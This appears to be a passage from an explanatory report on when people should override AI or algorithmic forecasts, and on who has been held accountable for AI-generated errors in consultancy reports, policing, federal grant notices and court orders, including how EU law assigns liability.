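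Letting only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify that group reliably, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. The judges also worked quickly, usually deciding from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. An analyst who can spend a day investigating one forecast might do better, but would be trying to improve on a more capable system than a points-based risk score.

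### Why people reject a good forecaster

People may change or ignore forecasts because they have lost confidence in the system, even if they have no better information. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Most participants were willing to rely on the algorithm before they saw it perform. After seeing it make errors, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human.

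One explanation, from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, is that people expect an algorithm to always make some errors but believe a person could get everything right. This is a serious obstacle for forecasting systems, since even a perfectly calibrated one regularly misses.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with findings of algorithm aversion if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust after seeing mistakes. When an organisation introduces a forecasting system, staff may therefore scrutinise its forecasts too little in the first month and override them too often after the first obvious mistake.

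Letting people make small changes to a model's forecasts can help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 288 people predicted how well high-school students had done on a maths test. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. Others could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, or change only half of them.

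People were considerably more likely to use the model if they could change its predictions, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a further experiment, how much they could change the predictions made little difference to whether they used the model, so they seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much.

Letting staff adjust a system's forecasts can improve an organisation's average accuracy even if the adjustments make those forecasts worse, because more staff may then use the system. Suppose the system has an average Brier score of 0.15 (lower is better) and the staff alone score 0.20. If half of the staff refuse to use a system they can't adjust, the organisation's average is 0.175. If small adjustments worsen the system's score to 0.16 but persuade 80% of the staff to use it, the average improves to 0.168. Allowing adjustments has no such benefit if the organisation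 can simply adopt the system's forecasts, which would give it an average of 0.15.

### People working with language models

In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from an AI assistant. One group used an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo that was instructed to forecast as superforecasters do. Another group used one designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, which used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

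The gain from the overconfident assistant suggests that people can benefit from discussing a question even with a flawed adviser. However, one of the six questions had an outsized effect on the results. The main comparison was between groups of people, so it shows that the assistants helped people but doesn't show whether people improved on the assistants' forecasts. Far more accurate systems have since replaced these models.

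*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 78 people in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other 14 each had one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person gave their own probability. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

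| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the nine people whose forecasts scored 0.038, better than any of the models alone. They scored higher than the others on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. But the 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. An organisation that gave all its staff this kind of access would have forecast less accurately than if it had used the models' forecasts unchanged.

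The result for the best group needs a larger test. Nobody assigned people to a way of working, so the nine people in that group may have been better forecasters to begin with. Sorting people into groups afterwards can also produce a misleading pattern, particularly if whoever sorts them knows their scores, and the paper does not say whether that person did. Teammates discussed the same questions, so the nine provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. Some other results are also strange. For example, the people who checked their own guesses scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

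In April 2023, Chakravorti and colleagues had 97 researchers trade alongside automated agents on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications and were not language models. The closing price of a "will replicate" contract served as the probability that the finding would hold up.

On their own, the agents predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, and 17 did. Adding people changed five predictions to "will not replicate", two correctly and three incorrectly, so the combined markets got 16 right. The combined markets had smaller average errors than the agents alone in four fields and larger ones in two. Based on closing prices, the Brier score was 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the combined markets. Both were barely better than the 0.25 baseline, so the experiment provides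 little evidence about what people would add to a good system.

### Four rules for overrides

An organisation could forbid overrides, allow them only when someone states a new fact, average the person's forecast with the system's, or let people change whatever they like. To compare these rules, suppose a system gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and an expert wants to raise every forecast to 90%. The true chance is 90% for the events where the expert has important information the system lacks, and 70% for the rest.

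Under the rule that requires a new fact, a colleague checks the reason for each change. Suppose the colleague accepts three-quarters of the justified changes and one-eighth of the unjustified ones. The table shows how much each rule adds to the best possible average Brier score, so smaller numbers are better.

| Rule | Expert is right in 20 cases | Expert is right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.008 | 0.024 |
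| Override only with a new fact | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Full discretion | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Forbidding overrides makes sense when people rarely know anything that the system doesn't. It would have improved on most of the judges' decisions, but it also prevents people from correcting the forecast in rare cases like Meehl's broken leg, when they do know something the system doesn't.

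Requiring a new fact does best in this example, but only because the colleague rejects most of the bad reasons. If the colleague accepted more than 15 of the 80 unjustified changes in the first column, forbidding overrides would do better. The four companies had no such check. Three of their systems let staff write notes about their changes, but staff wrote them too irregularly to be able to explain past changes from them. Fildes and colleagues recommend making people choose a reason from a standard list, which could discourage changes based on hunches and would show which kinds of reason turn out to be sound.

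With a language model, the expert can also give the new fact to the system and run it again. If a takeover forecast relied on a lapsed bid, the analyst could supply the live offer and get a new probability, without having to guess how much the fact matters. The analyst should first check whether the system had already used the fact, because otherwise the forecast might count it twice.

Averaging a person's forecast with the program's limits the damage from a bad change but also weakens a good one. When Fildes and colleagues tried this on later data from the manufacturers, the mean error of raised forecasts fell from 42.5% to 38.1%, but the program alone had an error of 32.3%. For forecasts that the retailer had lowered, averaging increased the mean error from 23.6% to 27.8%. The planners had seen the program's forecast before making their own, so averaging just halved every change. Averaging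 works better when people write down their estimate before they see the system's, because the two forecasts are then more likely to contain different errors. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group's combined judgement less accurate.

Full discretion is best reserved for people with a good record of overrides, but building that record takes a long time. If an expert who raises forecasts from 70% to 90% is right 75% of the time, about 400 changed forecasts must resolve before there is an 80% chance of showing that the changes help. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the number is about 2,900. So most organisations will have to judge their experts as a group, or judge changes by the type of reason given for them.

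For most organisations, requiring a new fact before anyone overrides a forecast seems the most sensible starting point. This rule would allow the well-informed changes that helped the manufacturers while blocking many of the hunches. None of these studies tested it directly, however, so an organisation that adopts it should keep scoring the forecasts as they stood before any overrides.

### Testing people against the best systems of 2026

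A fair test would use questions that have not yet resolved and record three probabilities for each. The person would write down an estimate before seeing the system's forecast and its evidence, then submit a revised probability with a reason. The organisation could score all four rules on the same questions, because these records would be enough to calculate the forecast each rule would have produced.

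If the system makes its forecast on Monday and the person changes it on Wednesday, the person may do better only because of Tuesday's news. The organisation should therefore run the system again when the person submits the final probability. In the follow-up to the Berkeley study, Ming plans to fix the time of each forecast relative to the market price for a similar reason.

Most of the benefit will probably come from the few questions on which the person and the AI system disagree widely. If two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts improves the expected Brier score by a quarter of the squared difference between them. For forecasts of 30% and 36%, about the typical gap between the professionals and the best bots in Metaculus's spring contest, the gain is only 0.0009. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, it is 0.0225. An organisation could therefore reserve its experts' time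 for questions on which their first estimate is far from the system's.

The test should also include a forecast from another company's model, since that costs much less than an expert's time. If averaging in the second model helps as much as averaging in the person, the organisation doesn't need the person for that purpose. If people's revised forecasts beat both alternatives, the organisation should also try rerunning the system with the facts behind their changes. If the rerun does as well as the person's forecast, people are adding useful information but don't need to set the probability themselves. If the person still does better, that would be good evidence that human judgement adds accuracy even to the best systems.

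## Who has answered for errors so far, and what the law provides

When an AI-written document has turned out to be wrong, the people and organisations that used it have usually answered for the error, if anyone has, and the companies that made the AI systems rarely have. In the four cases below, the problem was exposed only after an outsider asked questions. The consequences for those who should have checked the document ranged from losing a job to none that are publicly known.

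### A consultant's report in Australia

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers. The consultancy Deloitte wrote the review, which cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book she had never written. He went on to find up to 20 errors. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

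Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivering the review, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but neither side publicly named a person who had approved the references.

The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, the invented sources in the original made the recommendations look better supported than they were.

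### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

Members of Parliament questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, who at first denied that his force had used AI. In January 2026 he told them that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days. An official inspection had also found that the force exaggerated other evidence, so the invented match alone did not end his career.

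Anyone with a list of fixtures could have found the error in a minute. The police's broader claim, that the visiting fans were likely to cause disorder, was a forecast. Nobody could ever check whether it was right, because the fans were banned and the match went ahead without them.

### Studies behind a federal health policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled 53 of its 67 grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. It also published notices inviting applications for new grants. The notices required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject.

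Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued, looked up all seven citations. Five did not exist as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support the department's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the notice cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex.

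In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) stopped HHS from awarding money under the new notices while the case continued. Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find in that ruling that anyone had used AI. The citations were only one of his reasons. Another was that the law reserves one group of these grants for programmes already proven to work, and HHS itself had written that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy.

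The people who lost most had nothing to do with the citations. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that the cancelled grants, worth nearly $70 million, would stay cancelled for now. One provider had already started laying off staff. The department gave other reasons for cancelling the grants, so the citations did not cause those losses, but it used the citations to argue for what would replace the old programmes.

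There appears to be no public account of who wrote or approved the footnotes. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that HHS did not respond to a request for comment from The Washington Post. It adds that in 2025 the newspaper found that a White House report on children's health, led by the health secretary, cited several non-existent studies. That discovery evidently did not lead to a reliable check of the seven references.

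### A court order and its faulty correction

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case, cited statements by witnesses who did not exist or had never appeared, and quoted words that were not in the law. The state's lawyers pointed this out, and he replaced the order three days later.

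Wingate gave no explanation until a senator asked for one. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, he wrote that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that his staff had published the draft without the usual reviews (Wingate, 2025). He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He had since told a second clerk to review every draft independently and required staff to attach a printed copy of every case cited.

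The corrected order contained another invented case, which came to light at an appeal hearing more than a year later, after Wingate had made the order part of a longer-lasting injunction. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. HotAir's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a piece on a partisan site that quotes the opinion at length, shows that the appeals court also thought Wingate had got the law wrong. The court objected that he had removed the false facts without explaining why the order was still justified.

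The case passed from Wingate to a new judge, and he was publicly rebuked. He did not describe the action taken against the clerk. The teachers, parents and students who had sued lost their injunction and had to continue before the new judge, although they had not written the order.

This case is evidence against the idea that naming a checker is enough. Wingate accepted that verifying the citations was his job, and he had a review procedure, but the first order did not go through it and the replacement still contained an error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes a similar incident in New Jersey, where an intern had used ChatGPT against the judge's rules. Both judges focused their explanations on junior staff. That resembles the moral crumple zone, except that the intern and the clerk had themselves chosen to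 use the tools.

### How often courts find invented material

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. It listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

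The database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses any false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases. Legal Reader (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 53% of 3,609 recorded errors were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. In AI research reports, real sources that don't support the claim are much more common than invented ones. The difference may be partly because invented cases are easier to detect. An opposing lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to see that the filing misdescribes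 it.

Most cases do not end in a fine. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found an order to pay money in 158 (27%) and a professional sanction in 116 (20%). The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These figures include orders to pay the other side's legal fees. Many of the remaining cases ended in a warning or an order to correct the filing.

### Whether sanctions deter

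In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's state bar association, Langham (2026) counted the American cases in the database on 27 July 2026. The daily rates and percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases per day | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
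| Ending in a fine | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referred for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Charlotin's remark that cases have plateaued is compatible with these figures, because the pace in 2026 has been roughly steady at more than twice the average for 2025. Legal Reader counted 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Between late July and 10 October, the database gained another 252 American cases, or about 3.4 a day. The comparison between years is approximate because some of the recent additions may be older decisions.

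A plateau in the number of cases would not show that sanctions work. If lawyers used AI twice as often and the number of cases stayed the same, they would be making half as many detected errors per use, but the cause could be better tools rather than fear of punishment. The number could also level off because judges had stopped writing about routine incidents.

The share of cases ending in a fine fell by about half, although Langham sees a crackdown in the enforcement figures. The share involving people without lawyers barely changed, so it doesn't explain the fall. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties, which would make the fall smaller.

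The typical fine gives lawyers little financial reason to check. Suppose a lawyer saves $500 worth of time by not checking a filing, one unchecked filing in five contains an invented case, and courts catch half of those. If 27% of the lawyers caught pay $3,000, the average fine per unchecked filing is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000, or about $81. A suspension or the loss of a client or reputation could cost far more. But a lawyer who trusts the tool will not expect any of these consequences, so a higher fine would do little to make that lawyer check.

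Courts often seem to punish the response to an error more than the error itself. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions and, when challenged, submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In two federal appeals in 2026, the judges wrote that lawyers might, or probably would, have received lighter penalties if they had been more open.

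This approach encourages people to admit mistakes, which is valuable because others may already be relying on the false citation. But it also gives people less reason to check beforehand, and it can encourage superficial corrections. An Oregon court called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the legal claims that depended on them. A proper correction would have to identify which conclusions lost their support and whether other evidence still justified them.

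### Professional duties to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check citations before they began using AI. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for making a reasonable inquiry into its claims. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies similar professional duties to the use of AI. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. It also requires managers to set clear policies for their firms, so the duty falls on institutions as well as on the person who signs.

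The duty still applies when the product is a specialised one. In one case that Vaquill AI describes, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers, and the court warned that even tools from trusted legal suppliers can make such errors.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers need new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided in 2024 that existing duties were enough. The Tenth Circuit has proposed a rule that would require human verification from January 2027. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) points out that the Fifth Circuit's own notice cited a rule on bankruptcy appeals when it apparently meant one on professional discipline. A law firm then repeated the mistake. There is no evidence that AI caused it, and human-written documents also contain bad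 citations.

Interim guidance for judges recommends independent verification and makes both those who use AI and those who approve its use accountable for the work. This keeps a judge from blaming a clerk who in turn points to the judge's signature. But federal judges can't be fined on an opposing party's motion, as lawyers can, so in practice their main penalties are reversal and embarrassment.

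Lawyers are unusual in having an opponent who is paid to find their mistakes. A policy report inside a ministry often has no such reader. Journals' authorship rules give researchers duties similar to lawyers', but a reader who finds a bad citation usually cannot make them respond.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and reject the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the systems, and keep their logs for at least six months.

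These articles combine two of the four views, because a person oversees the system while the supplier and employer must make that oversight possible. The articles set no minimum for how many errors the person must catch. Green's objection to earlier policies still applies, since an organisation could teach its staff about automation bias without testing whether they notice a wrong answer.

Most of the systems in this field fall outside these articles. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, credit, policing, migration and justice. The list includes tools intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, with exceptions for limited preparatory tasks, but it generally doesn't include tools for lawyers, consultants or people writing medical reviews. It usually covers systems that estimate whether a person will repay a loan, but it doesn't cover those that forecast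 inflation or a neighbouring country's steel tariff.

If events like the four cases above happened in the EU, only the judge's order would clearly involve a listed use. Even then, it would be harder to determine who had to meet the supplier's duties, because the court used a general search tool rather than a product designed for judges. The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

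Another provision, Article 50, covers more AI-written reports. It requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption gives organisations a reason to name someone responsible, but a ten-second approval could also qualify.

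Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The money does not go to the people harmed, who would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### Product liability and suppliers' terms

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

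The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that have no professional use. It excludes purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. If a faulty summary led a clinic to give a patient a dangerous dose, the patient might have a claim. A company that lost €2 million because of a faulty market report could not claim under the directive. Most of the harm in the four cases above, such as lost grants, a wasted fee or exclusion from a football match, would not qualify.

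Even the patient would face a difficult argument, because the directive's introduction states that information is not a product. The manufacturer could therefore say that its software worked as designed and only the content was wrong. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a similar case about a newspaper health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI system's output is more closely tied to the product than a columnist's advice is to a newspaper, because the software itself produces the error. Courts will have to decide whether that makes a difference.

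The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Claims for financial loss therefore depend mainly on contracts and each country's law.

Suppliers write those contracts to protect themselves. In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals, for example, OpenAI tells users to evaluate the accuracy of the output and not to rely on it as their only source of facts. It also limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person, but this rule doesn't apply to losses the directive doesn't cover.

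Warnings about errors have already helped one AI supplier in court. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money. The journalist found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in 2025. The court cited the company's warnings, among other reasons, and found no evidence that he had suffered any loss. The journalist's checking had prevented that harm, which also reduced OpenAI's exposure to liability.

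An organisation that passes on an AI system's answers to the public has a weaker defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about discounted fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

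### Who answers for a forecast that did not come true

Usually nobody answers for a forecast that was reasonable when the system made it. A negligence claim depends on whether someone took proper care given what they could have known, and an unlikely event can happen even after a sound forecast. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 200 towns a 2% chance of flooding this year. On average, four of them will flood, and a forecaster that had to pay for each flood would pay about four times, even though its forecasts were correct.

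The same principle protects the people who act on the forecast. American courts sometimes use a test from the judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). By that test, the €50,000 flood barrier that would prevent €1 million of damage is worth building only if the risk is above 5%. A council that decides against it at a risk of 2% has acted reasonably even if the town then floods. At 20%, the same decision would be much harder to defend.

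If the true risk was 8%, the barrier was worth building, and residents would want to know why the forecast was 2%. The engineer might be at fault for approving a forecast that used last year's river readings. The council might be at fault if it knew that towns with a 2% forecast had been flooding far more often than that. If the software was defective, the new directive could in principle let residents claim from its manufacturer for damage to their homes. If none of these applied, the residents or their insurers would bear the loss.

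Italian courts drew a similar distinction between failing to predict an earthquake and giving people an unfounded reason to feel safe. In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the city of L'Aquila, days after experts met to assess the risk. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for falsely reassuring residents. Higher courts later cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official, who had told the public that the small tremors were a good sign.

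Governments may escape liability even when a forecast rests on poor data. After a storm off New England in 1980, families of drowned fishermen sued because the US weather service had issued its forecast without readings from a broken buoy. They won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986. It held that people could not sue the government over policy choices such as how to maintain the buoys.

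These distinctions will matter for AI forecasts only if someone can reconstruct what information the system and its users had. The council would need to keep the forecast, its date, the evidence behind it, the system's version and past scores, and the reason for the decision. Without those records, residents would have little chance of showing whether the council had been careless or careful but unlucky.
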